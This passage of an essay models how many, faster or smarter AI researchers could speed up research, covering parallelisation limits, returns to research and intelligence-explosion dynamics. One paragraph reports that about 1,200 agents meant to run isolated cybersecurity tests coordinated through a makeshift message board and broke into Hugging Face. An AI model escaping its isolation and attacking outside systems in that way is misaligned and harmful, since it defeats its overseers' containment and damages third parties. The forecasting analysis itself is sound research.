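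Suppose each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of working and takes one round of planning and experiment. A team that makes one attempt per round needs ten rounds on average. If it makes n independent attempts at once, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^n, and the average number of rounds is one divided by that chance. With twenty simultaneous attempts, the chance is 88% and the average is 1.14 rounds. With a hundred, the average is barely above one round, and it can never fall below that because even a successful attempt takes a full round.

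The first twenty copies therefore make this step almost nine times faster, while increasing their number another fivefold makes it only 14% faster. The stepping-on-toes exponent, λ, is about 0.73 for the first increase and 0.08 for the second. It falls because more copies can barely speed up the step any further, even though nobody repeats anyone else's work or wastes time in meetings. This is a good reason to doubt that one λ can describe both a tenfold and a millionfold increase in researchers.

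The economist Richard Nelson worked out a more realistic case in 1961, which Scherer retells. An air force wants a new fighter aircraft but doesn't know which design will turn out well. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that it shows the design is good, in which case finishing the aircraft takes another $50 million and 20 months. If the design is poor, finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months.

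With one prototype, the programme takes 58 months on average and costs $90 million. With two built side by side, it takes 50.8 months and costs $88 million, because the second prototype makes the air force less likely to end up with a poor design, and this saves more than the prototype costs. A third saves about four more months but raises the cost to about $91 million. However many prototypes the air force builds, the programme takes at least 40 months, because a prototype takes 20 months and finishing a good design takes another 20.

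Scherer adds an option that Nelson left out. The air force could build one prototype, abandon it if the design is poor and then try another, up to three times. This would cost $80.4 million, less than any of the parallel plans, but would take 65.7 months. Trying designs one after another saves money because an early success makes the later attempts unnecessary, while trying them together saves time. Cheap AI researchers would make parallel attempts more attractive, though the prototypes would still cost money.

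The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, is a famous example of spending more to finish sooner. In 1942 nobody knew which method would produce enough uranium or plutonium for a weapon, so the government supported five, which planners expected to cost about $100 million each, and carried four through to production. It also developed two bomb designs.

Choosing a single method early would have been risky, because the ranking of the five methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, according to Scherer, the leading candidates were gaseous diffusion, which separates uranium atoms by their speed through a barrier, and centrifuges, which separate them by spinning. The centrifuges proved too difficult to develop, and the government cancelled their plant within a year. Gaseous diffusion succeeded, and together with electromagnetic separation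 it supplied the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Pursuing the methods in parallel meant that the project did not have to start again after a wrong choice, but even the right plant still took years to build and run.

The methods also relied on different physics, so the problem that held up the centrifuges did not affect the others. Twenty copies of one AI, however, might all overlook the same thing. Their twenty attempts would then be little more useful than one, and the figure of 1.14 rounds would be far too optimistic. A developer could reduce the risk by giving the copies different instructions or using several models.

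Running attempts in parallel also helps less when the team learns from failures. Suppose the first failure teaches the team enough to raise each later attempt's chance of success from 10% to 50%. Making one attempt at a time then takes 2.8 rounds on average instead of ten, while twenty simultaneous attempts still take a little over one. Twenty copies therefore make the step two and a half times faster, rather than nine times faster.

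### Fewer copies running faster

Faster thinking avoids most of these losses. If every researcher in a field thinks ten times faster, and the work requires only thought, ten years of work takes one year. The same people have the same ideas in the same order, so there is no extra duplication and nobody new to coordinate. The pace rises in proportion to thinking speed, regardless of λ. Steps with a fixed duration, such as waiting for cells to grow, reduce the gain.

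This comparison is a way to check whether a value of λ is believable. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, applied it after another forecaster proposed 0.4 as a median for research at AI companies. At that value, a thousand average researchers at OpenAI would achieve no more than one who thinks about 16 times faster, because a thousand raised to the power 0.4 is about 16. With a λ of 0.2, one average researcher thinking at four times normal speed would match all thousand.

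Greenblatt finds this very hard to believe. He thinks it slightly plausible that OpenAI's best researcher, running 16 times faster, could compete with the whole company, but the equation assumes an average researcher. He finds 0.4 much easier to accept for smaller changes, since it implies that a hundred researchers thinking 2.5 times faster could match a thousand at normal speed. His median estimate for the changes most likely to matter is about 0.55.

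His objection is convincing, within limits, and it fits the example of parallel attempts, where the exponent was high for the first few copies and then fell sharply. A λ of 0.4 can be reasonable for a company that already has thousands of researchers without applying all the way down to a single researcher.

Greenblatt then noticed that he and the other forecaster might be talking about different quantities. He was comparing more workers with faster workers, whereas an exponent estimated from real research data also reflects shortages of laboratories or computing power, which would slow one very fast researcher just as they slow a thousand ordinary ones.

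The same distinction matters for Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how quickly AI might automate the economy. By default, the model raises research effort to a power of 0.7, which Davidson calls a parallelisation penalty. A critic argued that the penalty should be much heavier and calculated that an exponent of 0.1 would delay full automation from 2040 to 2045 under the model's best-guess settings. Another forecaster tried the same change under two other sets of assumptions and got delays of two and three years.

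Davidson conceded that his penalty might be too light, but replied that a heavy penalty would make the arrival of AGI more dramatic, since developers could run fewer copies at much higher speed. The critic did not address this point in response.

Whether Davidson is right depends on how many copies there are. Suppose a field has a thousand human researchers, and a developer has enough chips to run a thousand AI researchers at human speed. The developer could instead run fewer of them faster. If running a copy faster takes proportionally more chips and the work consists entirely of thinking, the results are as follows.

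| Use of the same chips | Pace relative to the human field, λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies at human speed | 1 | 1 |
| 100 copies, 10 times faster | 4 | 2 |
| 10 copies, 100 times faster | 16 | 4 |

Here the heavier penalty does produce the bigger jump, because the developer no longer relies on a large group that was achieving little for its size. The result reverses once the AI researchers greatly outnumber the humans they replace. With fifty times as many researchers, each fifty times faster, the pace rises about 770-fold if λ is 0.7 and 240-fold if it is 0.4. Davidson's argument also fails to the extent that scarce equipment is the reason λ is low, since fewer, faster researchers would still be waiting for the same machines.

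### How fast AI models think and what speed costs

There are few good measurements of thinking speed. People speak at 100 to 150 words a minute, which is about three tokens a second. One rough estimate puts language models in 2025 at about a hundred times that speed. But a model may write out thousands of tokens of reasoning to reach a conclusion that a specialist would see at once, and people probably think faster than they talk. Models' speed advantage in research could therefore be much less than a hundredfold.

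*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 post on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, assumes that AI researchers will work fifty times faster than people. Working around the clock accounts for a factor of three. Some of the rest comes from better coordination and from giving easy tasks to smaller, faster models. The post concedes that the first AI researchers may be slower and fewer if they need a lot of computing power to reason well.

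The post assumes that, once algorithms have improved enough, an AI researcher at human speed will need a fifth of an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip for AI, and one at fifty times human speed will need ten H100s. One researcher at the faster speed therefore needs as many chips as fifty at human speed. The post notes that this ignores the efficiency gained by running an AI more slowly. A chip does the most work when it handles many requests together, and answering each one faster means handling fewer at a time, which leaves part of the chip idle.

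Extra speed can still be worth a considerable premium. For work that is all thinking, doubling every copy's speed doubles the pace. Getting the same result from more copies takes 2^(1/λ) times as many, which is 2.7 times if λ is 0.7 and 5.7 times if it is 0.4. A developer should therefore choose double the speed whenever it takes less than 2^(1/λ) times as many chips per copy. The lower λ is, the more chips per copy a developer should be willing to use for speed, until the chips can go no faster.

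### The SlowCorp thought experiment

All these calculations leave out the chips that AI companies need for experiments. The AI Futures Project post compares three imaginary companies to estimate the combined effect of speed, numbers and quality when the supply of those chips stays fixed.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
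| Quality of staff | all like the median at a leading AI company | a normal mixture | all like the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp is an AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI has taken over its research. Its researchers think fifty times faster than people, so its fifty years of work take one calendar year. SlowCorp is the opposite case, with staff who are fifty times slower than people. All three have the same total computing power, and the comparison leaves out any advantage from being able to run a single training job for years.

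The author guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's entire output in a tenth of a year or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar to the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so AutomatedCorp should make algorithmic progress at least about ten times faster than NormalCorp. The author's best guess is twenty times. Anyone who thinks that slower staff would severely hurt a company but faster staff would barely help it has to explain what is special about human thinking speed.

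The post considers most of the possible explanations. Crowding gets worse as a company grows, so the example cuts staff only fivefold at SlowCorp but increases them fiftyfold at AutomatedCorp. This is equivalent to a λ of 0.7 for the cut and 0.3 for the increase, which makes the effect of each a little over threefold. A week may also be too short to get anything started, a problem AutomatedCorp doesn't have, so the author suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks. SlowCorp also loses its best people, who may matter far more than the average employee, while AutomatedCorp only brings everyone else up to their level.

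A more serious difficulty is that research needs a balance of inputs. A wheat farmer who loses 99% of their water loses most of the crop, but getting a hundred times as much water would add very little. AI companies may similarly have settled on a sensible mix of staff and chips, in which case losing labour would hurt more than gaining it would help. The author doubts that this matters much, because the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and has remained useful throughout.

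One critic replies that the relevant measure is the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, rather than total computing power, because that number may be what limits progress. It has not grown as computing power has, because the models have grown too. The author answers that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model, trained with about a thousandth of the computing power, and run many experiments near that size. This would give up a little over four years of progress in algorithms at the start. The critic accepts that the plan could work but doubts that small experiments can reveal everything. For example, researchers might never have discovered how to train reasoning models if they had worked only with systems the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

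A second critic notes that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and that nobody today would know how to use that many. Its normal training runs would not finish within the week. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have automated far more of its experiments and designed training runs that finish in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but how much slower is very hard to guess. People at first expect SlowCorp to fail largely because they imagine it using methods designed for a different company, and AutomatedCorp's researchers would have plenty of time to adapt their methods.

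This is a strong objection to the figure of ten, which has no support apart from that feeling, but a weaker one to the idea that faster researchers would help a good deal. The author points out that people fifty times slower than us could make the same comparison and would be just as tempted to conclude that thinking even faster would add little. They would be wrong if our companies really make much faster progress than theirs.

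Even the author's guess of a twentyfold gain is small compared with the increase in labour behind it. AutomatedCorp has fifty times the staff working fifty times as fast, or 2,500 times the research labour, all of the highest quality. A twentyfold gain from that corresponds to an exponent of about 0.38. If AI research were all thinking, the extra speed alone would make progress fifty times faster. A guess of twenty therefore implies that the fixed supply of chips cancels more than half of what speed could add, as well as everything that the extra staff and their greater skill could add.

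## The limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once

If λ stays constant, enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast at today's level of technology. Trammell doubts this, and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. Suppose a thousand engineers would take a year to double its productivity. Doubling it in ten minutes would require progress about 53,000 times faster, and with a λ of 0.7 the growth equation implies that 5.5 billion engineers could do it.

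Trammell argues that no number of engineers could make a factory more productive immediately. They would have to identify an improvement, install it and test it, and they would probably need several rounds of this before productivity rose at all. Better tools could shorten the work. An accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once, and better robots might rebuild the factory much sooner. So the limit holds for anyone who has only today's tools, but it isn't necessarily a law of physics.

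The example is convincing proof that some limit exists. But ten minutes is an extreme deadline, and a limit that makes it impossible to meet might make no difference over a year.

### Trammell's model

In Trammell's July 2026 paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, the effective amount of research depends on whichever is scarcer, raw research effort or "parallelisation technology". This is his term for the tools and methods that let researchers divide up a project, work on the parts at the same time and combine the results. He cites Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that one project can use more computing power at once.

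Combining that rule with the growth equation that MacAskill and Moorhouse use gives a simple version of the idea:

E = min(R, P)

g = α · E^λ · A^(−β)

R is the raw research effort, P is the most effort that current methods can use at once, and E is the smaller of the two. The second line is the earlier equation with E as the research effort. While R is below P, the model behaves as before. Once R exceeds P, adding researchers has no effect until P increases.

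Suppose a field starts with 1,000 AI researchers and could use 100,000. Each year, the number of AI researchers grows tenfold, while the number the field can use only doubles. With a λ of 0.7, and ignoring the fact that new ideas get harder to find, the pace of progress changes as follows.

| Year | Copies | Ceiling | Pace if there were no ceiling | Pace with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 1 |
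| 1 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 400,000 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 1 million | 800,000 | 126 | 108 |
| 4 | 10 million | 1.6 million | 631 | 175 |
| 5 | 100 million | 3.2 million | 3,162 | 284 |

By the fifth year, about 97% of the copies contribute nothing. But a technology that would have taken the original thousand researchers a century takes about 3.2 years with or without the ceiling, because most of the work is finished before the ceiling takes effect. It would take 5 years if the field could use only 10,000 researchers at the start, and 8 years if it could use only the 1,000 it already had.

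A forecaster therefore needs to know both how high the limit is when AGI arrives and how fast it rises. Trammell thinks the limit has usually risen fast enough that a shortage of researchers mattered more than the limit did. That would explain why economists could leave the limit out of their models, but no field's workforce has ever grown tenfold every year.

### Why returns to research above 1 mean acceleration

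This limit matters especially in AI research, where better software lets a developer run more AI researchers, who can then improve the software further. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns and greatly accelerate AI progress. Such an intelligence explosion would also change the timetable for every other technology, because it would determine the number and ability of AI researchers.

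The argument depends on the returns to research, r, which Davidson defines as the number of times software doubles when the total thinking that has gone into it doubles. If r is 2, doubling that total makes the software four times as good.

Suppose AI does all the research, using a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets research effort equal to c × A, where c is the stock of chips and A is the efficiency of the software. Doubling the software's efficiency therefore doubles the amount of research the same chips do.

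Ideas get harder to find, so if we take λ as 1 for simplicity, the next doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one. Twice as much effort is available, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long. That ratio is below one whenever r is above 1, in which case each doubling takes less time than the one before.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the previous one | Software improvement needed before progress is ten times faster |
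|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | never reached |
| 1 | 1 | never reached |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1,000,000-fold |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | about 130-fold |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | about 24-fold |

With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before. The equation implies that infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine times the length of the first, but real software would reach some limit long before then. The table also shows that by the time progress was ten times faster, the same chips would have to run the equivalent of a million times as many researchers as at the start, all of them still useful.

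In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden assume that AI which fully automates AI research would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They use values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, which covers both an early boost that soon fades and an acceleration that feeds on itself. They count improvements in the quality of AI researchers as additional researchers. Their parameters include diminishing returns to parallel labour, but Trammell objects that such discounts stay the same however many researchers there are.

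### Why the estimates of r differ so much

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that, on a path of steady growth, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when it takes less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Research effort should combine human staff, the chips that run experiments and the chips that run AI researchers, each weighted by its share of spending.

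Both growth rates are uncertain. The efficiency estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect include 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training at the largest scale, threefold for that stage in another study, and tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If research effort has grown 2.5-fold a year, in line with their figures of two- to threefold growth in staff at leading companies, these estimates give r values of 1.0, 1.2 and 2.5. Progress would hold steady at the lowest value and accelerate sharply at the highest. This range does not include the uncertainty about research effort.

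In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for r from three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

The estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who are more cautious about them. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they stress that the true value could be above or below 1. Counting published papers as research effort misses ideas borrowed from other fields, and counting only a company's own staff and chips misses outside research. They also warn against applying the equation far beyond the conditions it was fitted to, partly because it may not be possible to split research among enough workers.

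Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's present chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. At full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply that AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

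### Trammell's three cases

When the number of researchers who can usefully work at once is limited, the result depends on both whether r is above 1 and how fast better technology raises that limit.

Let φ be the number of times the ceiling doubles when software doubles, and suppose r is above 1. The number of copies on a fixed stock of chips doubles once for each doubling of software. In the simple version of the model, Trammell's three cases are then:

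| How fast the ceiling rises | What happens after full automation |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the number of copies (φ is 1 or more) | Progress accelerates just as in the standard model |
| More slowly than the copies, but fast enough to outweigh harder ideas (φ is between 1/r and 1) | Progress still accelerates, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to offset harder ideas (φ equals 1/r) | Progress may be faster than before, but it stops accelerating |

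Below 1/r, progress slows once the ceiling takes effect. Trammell describes the middle case as one in which the ceiling improves faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research inputs.

The ceiling has to rise by at least 78% with every doubling of software if r is 1.2, or by at least 44% if r is 1.9, or the acceleration stops. A field with strong returns can therefore keep accelerating even if its methods of coordination improve fairly slowly, while in a field near the threshold they have to improve almost as fast as the AI itself.

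In the third case, progress could still speed up enormously before reaching the ceiling, if the ceiling starts at a thousand times the number of human researchers. If the ceiling then doubles once a year and r is 1.2, software would eventually improve about 2.3-fold a year, however many more copies were available.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Toby Ord, describes a similar path. As AI takes over the work of building its successors, each generation takes less time and the growth rate climbs. But a generation still takes some time even at machine speed, so the growth rate levels off and growth approaches a very fast exponential. Growth ends when the technology reaches its limit. On this view, a model of ever-faster growth could fit the middle of the process well and still be wrong about what follows.

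### What limits parallel work in AI research

AI research can't all be done in parallel, because researchers have to choose which experiments to run, and good choices depend on earlier results. Trammell shows that running every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result is impossible even in theory. A model with 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings if each parameter is a single bit. With today's storage, holding all those versions would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

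Experiments also have what Trammell calls serial depth. Much of a training run consists of calculations that need the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but do not necessarily make any single run finish sooner. Shortening a run takes new technology, such as faster chips. Chan and colleagues put the longest training runs at three months or more. If every new generation of AI needed a run that long, there could be at most four generations a year, however many researchers worked on them.

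Chan and colleagues suggest that developers may be able to avoid part of this wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run, or by using more efficient methods that reach a given ability with less training. They say that it is unclear how far either approach can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much such waits could hold back progress.

The thinking itself also needs coordination, though Trammell concedes that this may be much easier for AI systems than for people. New copies can start with everything the existing ones know, without years of training, and they can share code and experiment logs. They will also presumably not leave to found rival companies. He expects that switching from human to AI researchers could raise the limit a great deal, but only once. After that, developers would have to keep raising it through further research.

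One commentator on the paper goes further, arguing that AI systems with lasting memories could solve most of the coordination problem by exchanging their internal states directly instead of writing messages. The length of experiments would then matter more than the number of researchers. This is plausible but speculative, and better communication wouldn't let researchers split up a problem whose parts depend on one another.

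Running fewer AI copies at higher speed would also avoid the coordination limit, but they would still have to wait for experiments. Serial depth is therefore probably the harder of Trammell's two limits to overcome.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

A thousand copies of one AI can share results perfectly and still all hold the same opinions. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, who disagreed about it. He regards the similarity of today's AI copies as a severe limitation.

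A standard formula from statistics shows how quickly similarity cancels the benefit of numbers. Suppose n copies each judge how promising a research idea is, and the errors in their judgements have a correlation of ρ. Averaging all the judgements is then only as accurate as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred copies are equivalent to about nine independent judges, and a million copies to ten. With a correlation of 0.5, any number of copies is equivalent to at most two. The formula covers judgements about the same question, so it has little bearing on copies that carry out separate experiments. It matters most when a field has to choose which experiments to run.

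Those who think large numbers of copies would be useful reply that people are less varied than this comparison suggests and that copies can change. One of them imagines a machine that duplicates Ava, a talented AI researcher. Her copies start with the same training and ideas, but each could study something new, as human engineers do when they move to a different problem. On this view, doubling the number of Avas would very nearly double the research effort.

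A critic accepts this for the first few copies, but expects a company staffed entirely by Avas to have all of her blind spots. Both could be right, since one describes the first doublings and the other the last. Trammell also expects the problem to shrink eventually. AI models are far easier to alter than brains, so further training could make a group of copies more varied than a human team of the same size. Someone would first have to discover how to do that without making the copies worse researchers, which is a problem in parallelisation technology.

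### Whether AI progress sustains itself today

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Trammell, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human staff or chips. They measure each link in the feedback as an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself when

a + b · c > 1

Here a is the effect of better algorithms on further algorithmic improvement, with the ability of AI models held fixed. c is the effect of better algorithms on the ability of models, and b is the effect of that ability on algorithmic improvement. If a were 0.2, b were 0.5 and c were 1, the total, a + bc, would be 0.7 and growth would gradually slow. If b were 0.9 instead, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate.

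As a rough test, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each AI model. They calculate that each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% a point since coding agents arrived, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Over ten points, a gain of 15% a point would multiply productivity by about 4, and a gain of 9% by about 2.4.

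They conclude that AI progress is probably not sustaining its own acceleration yet, though the feedback has been getting stronger. Self-reported productivity is weak evidence, and they call the uncertainty in both the data and the model vast. Even a figure above 15% would show only that the condition held at that moment. b could later fall if research reached Trammell's ceiling, where adding AI researchers no longer produces more improvements.

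Progress might also come in what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. If AI could improve only some of the processes involved in training a model, Amdahl's law would apply to the cost of training. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other processes.

A similar ceiling exists for as long as some research tasks still need people. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), as in Benjamin Jones's model of bottlenecks, even unlimited computing power can't raise the amount of research a group can do above this ceiling. Making AI able to do more of the tasks raises it, but running more copies does not. AGI would remove this ceiling almost entirely, but the limits that Trammell describes would remain.

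### Evidence from large groups of agents

AI companies already run large numbers of research agents. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents ran at once on its main research platform, and that it had found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. These figures do not necessarily measure how many researchers can usefully work at once, even though leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers.

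The figures don't support such a precise reading. The 30,000 agents were not each equal to a human researcher, and they were not all working on one problem. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Most of the work still needed closer human involvement, so a shortage of human time may have slowed progress. The rise also took place over only five months, which left little time for a sustained effect.

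Experiments also compete with agents for chips. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI models for research. Without that data, or a comparison with the same company using 3,000 agents, outsiders can't tell how much the last 27,000 added. Anthropic's statement is also compatible with AI having made progress 1.5 times faster, which would be a considerable effect. But it is evidence against simply multiplying research effort by the number of agents.

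An incident at OpenAI shows that coordination among large numbers of agents is at least possible. Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation, coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. But breaking into a company is a task with a clear goal, and the incident doesn't show how much the later agents added.

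Trammell proposes a cleaner test, in which larger and larger groups of agents would work on the same research problem for the same fixed period. He suggests using NanoGPT, a small language model that researchers compete to train as quickly as possible. The experiment would show at what group size additional agents mostly repeat each other's work. Running it again with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise that limit. The fixed period matters because a long contest also uses up the easy improvements, which would make crowding look worse than it is.

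METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has used the same contest to study how progress depends on spending. It estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, and proposes finding the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI agents. Measuring progress against spending allows people and agents to be compared on the same scale, but it doesn't distinguish twenty agents working for a day from one agent working for twenty days, which is the difference Trammell's test is meant to find.

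The contest's past improvements could provide evidence without any new agents. Trammell suggests examining whether they work independently of one another. If they do, different teams could have found them at the same time, and a larger group might have finished years of work much sooner. If many of them help only in combination with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in order. Either result would be more informative about AI software than about drugs or robots, because researchers get a clear score from training a small model without having to grow cells or rebuild a factory.

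## Why a smarter researcher is not the same as many ordinary ones

More copies and faster copies can get through a list of experiments sooner. A researcher with better insight might write a different list. That possibility leads to an argument against using any fixed speedup factor:

1. A forecaster who divides a human timetable by a speedup factor assumes that AI would do the same research as humans, only sooner.
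2. Better insight changes which research gets done.
3. So no fixed factor can tell us how much sooner a technology would arrive.

Most forecasters who divide human research time by a speedup factor assume that AI would do the same research faster, but the factor can also include the effect of better insight. Once an AI had developed a technology, anyone could calculate such a factor by dividing the time humans would have needed by the time the AI took. It is hard to know the factor beforehand. Epoch AI compares the problem to a chess beginner trying to predict a grandmaster's moves. AI 2027 makes a guess anyway, and its factors of 250 and 2,000 for the most advanced systems cover better choices of experiment as well as speed.

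There is good evidence that better insight changes which research gets done. Iyer reports in *Does AI speed up research?* that biologists now use AlphaFold's predicted protein shapes to decide which experiments are worth running. Making a protein in the laboratory takes as long as before, but biologists can avoid making many of the proteins that would never have worked.

A fixed factor fails only if insight removes a much larger share of the experiments for some technologies than for others. If it removed two-thirds of the experiments from every project, forecasters could simply use a factor three times as large. A simple formula shows why the share would probably differ.

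### Rounds, thinking and waiting

Suppose a project consists of similar rounds, each with a period of thought followed by a wait for an experiment. The development time is

T = n(h/s + w)

Here n is the number of rounds, h is the years of human thought each round takes, s is the thinking speed, and w is the years of waiting per round. With ten rounds, each taking two years of thought and one year of waiting, human researchers need 30 years. The table shows how this total changes as AI researchers improve on human ones, with each row adding one change to the row above.

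| Researchers | Rounds | Wait per round | Development time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 10 | 1 year | 30 years | 1 |
| AI that thinks 100 times faster | 10 | 1 year | 10.2 years | 3 |
| It also needs fewer rounds | 3 | 1 year | 3.1 years | 10 |
| It also finds quicker experiments | 3 | 3 months | 0.81 years | 37 |
| It needs only one round | 1 | 3 months | 0.27 years | 111 |

Insight can shorten the wait for a result, or remove it. For example, a medical researcher might find a chemical in the blood that predicts a disease, and measure that instead of waiting for patients to fall ill.

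Dividing 30 years by a hundred gives 0.3 years, which is almost ten years too short if the AI only thinks faster and slightly too long if one round is enough. The hundredfold figure can therefore be wrong in either direction for the same project, depending on how many rounds the AI needs, which we can't work out from its thinking speed.

The speedup also varies between projects, even with the same AI, as Amdahl's law implies. If each round took about five weeks of thought instead of two years, thinking a hundred times faster would give a speedup of only 1.1.

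Insight and faster thinking shorten the project more together than their separate effects suggest. At human thinking speed, using insight to cut the project to one round with a three-month wait would make it 13 times faster. Faster thinking alone would make it 3 times faster. Multiplying the two gives 39, but the combined speedup is 111 times, because faster thinking shortens the project by a much larger factor once most of the waiting is gone.

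A fast thinker may also be able to replace some experiments with extra thought. Suppose careful planning could cut the ten rounds to three, but took twenty years of human thought per round instead of two. This would lengthen the project from 30 years to 63 for human researchers, but shorten it from 10.2 years to 3.6 for an AI that thinks a hundred times faster. Human timetables include many experiments that people run because experimenting is quicker for them than thinking, and AI researchers might reasonably skip a lot of them.

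The numbers are invented, and real rounds differ in length and overlap. The formula also doesn't show whether reducing the number of rounds requires a better researcher, since a large enough team can sometimes save rounds by making several attempts in parallel. If it always could, enough ordinary researchers could match a smarter one.

### Converting quality into copies

Some forecasting models, including Davidson and Houlden's, treat better insight as equivalent to having more copies of the same researcher. One commenter objected that this can't work for researchers far outside the human range. A few months after AI takes over AI research, the best systems might make advances in a month that no number of humans working in parallel could make in that time.

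The commenter imagines a clever person who can memorise and understand the entire internet. That person would be unlike any existing researcher or group of researchers, and might easily reach ideas that nobody else could. If so, how hard humans now find it to come up with new ideas would be a poor guide to this person's first year of work.

Davidson agrees that most of the progress would probably come from better researchers rather than more or faster ones. He measures gains in quality in small steps, working out how many extra copies of a researcher each step is worth. In his illustration, making researchers one standard deviation more productive has the same effect as tripling their number, which makes progress 1.5 times faster. (On a bell curve, about one person in six is at least one standard deviation above average.) He then assumes that each further standard deviation speeds up progress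 by another factor of 1.5.

In the model, raising researcher quality by six standard deviations makes progress about 11 times faster, which is equivalent to having 729 times as many researchers. Raising it by twelve makes progress 130 times faster, equivalent to about 530,000 times as many. Davidson accepts that literal copies would stop being useful long before that, and uses the number of copies as a unit of measurement. He assumes that quality can be exchanged for copies and that extra copies keep helping without limit. Both assumptions are unrealistic, but he hopes they roughly cancel out.

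This answers the objection as the commenter put it, because Davidson's method assumes that each gain in researcher quality is worth as much as the last, not that half a million average researchers can match a genius. That assumption is the weakest part of the method. Only about one person in a billion would be six standard deviations above average, and nobody has measured a researcher twelve standard deviations above.

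The gains from greater intelligence could grow beyond the human range. An AI that became the world's most intelligent researcher could find every idea that was easy for it but had been too hard for everyone before it. Davidson suggests testing this by comparing researchers' productivity. If the idea is right, the gap between the best researcher and the tenth best should be larger than gaps lower down.

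The gains could also shrink. In the example with ten rounds, insight can at most cut the number of rounds to one, and six steps of 1.5 times each are enough to reach that limit. After that, more insight helps only by shortening the waits or the thinking. We can't tell when this would happen by comparing today's researchers, because they mostly use the same equipment and methods.

Even the effect of a tenfold increase in effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) is uncertain. Davidson's median settings imply that it makes research progress four times faster. When he recalculated this from a survey of AI company researchers about the value of replacing median staff with experts, he got only 2.2 times. After a thousandfold increase, the two figures imply progress 64 times and 11 times faster. Davidson concedes that he may have given quality too much weight,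 but the lower figure also implies that doubling the number of copies is currently worth more than doubling the training compute behind each one, which he finds implausible.

### Why first-year students don't add up to Alec Radford

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, objects to the assumption that more researchers can substitute for better ones, even in ordinary AI research. His example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If research effort were a single quantity, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli calls this implausible and builds a model in which it isn't true.

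The model divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does on the tasks it can do with a given amount of computing power. Like extra students, extra copies of an AI are useless for a task that none of them can do.

Two limits apply to R, the total amount of research:

R ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

R ≤ L + X

L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and X is the number of researchers equivalent to the AI running on the available chips. The elasticity σ measures how well more work on one task makes up for less on another. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, a value at which it doesn't do so very well.

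The first limit is the ceiling that the remaining human tasks set, however much AI labour is available.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Most research possible, compared with humans alone |
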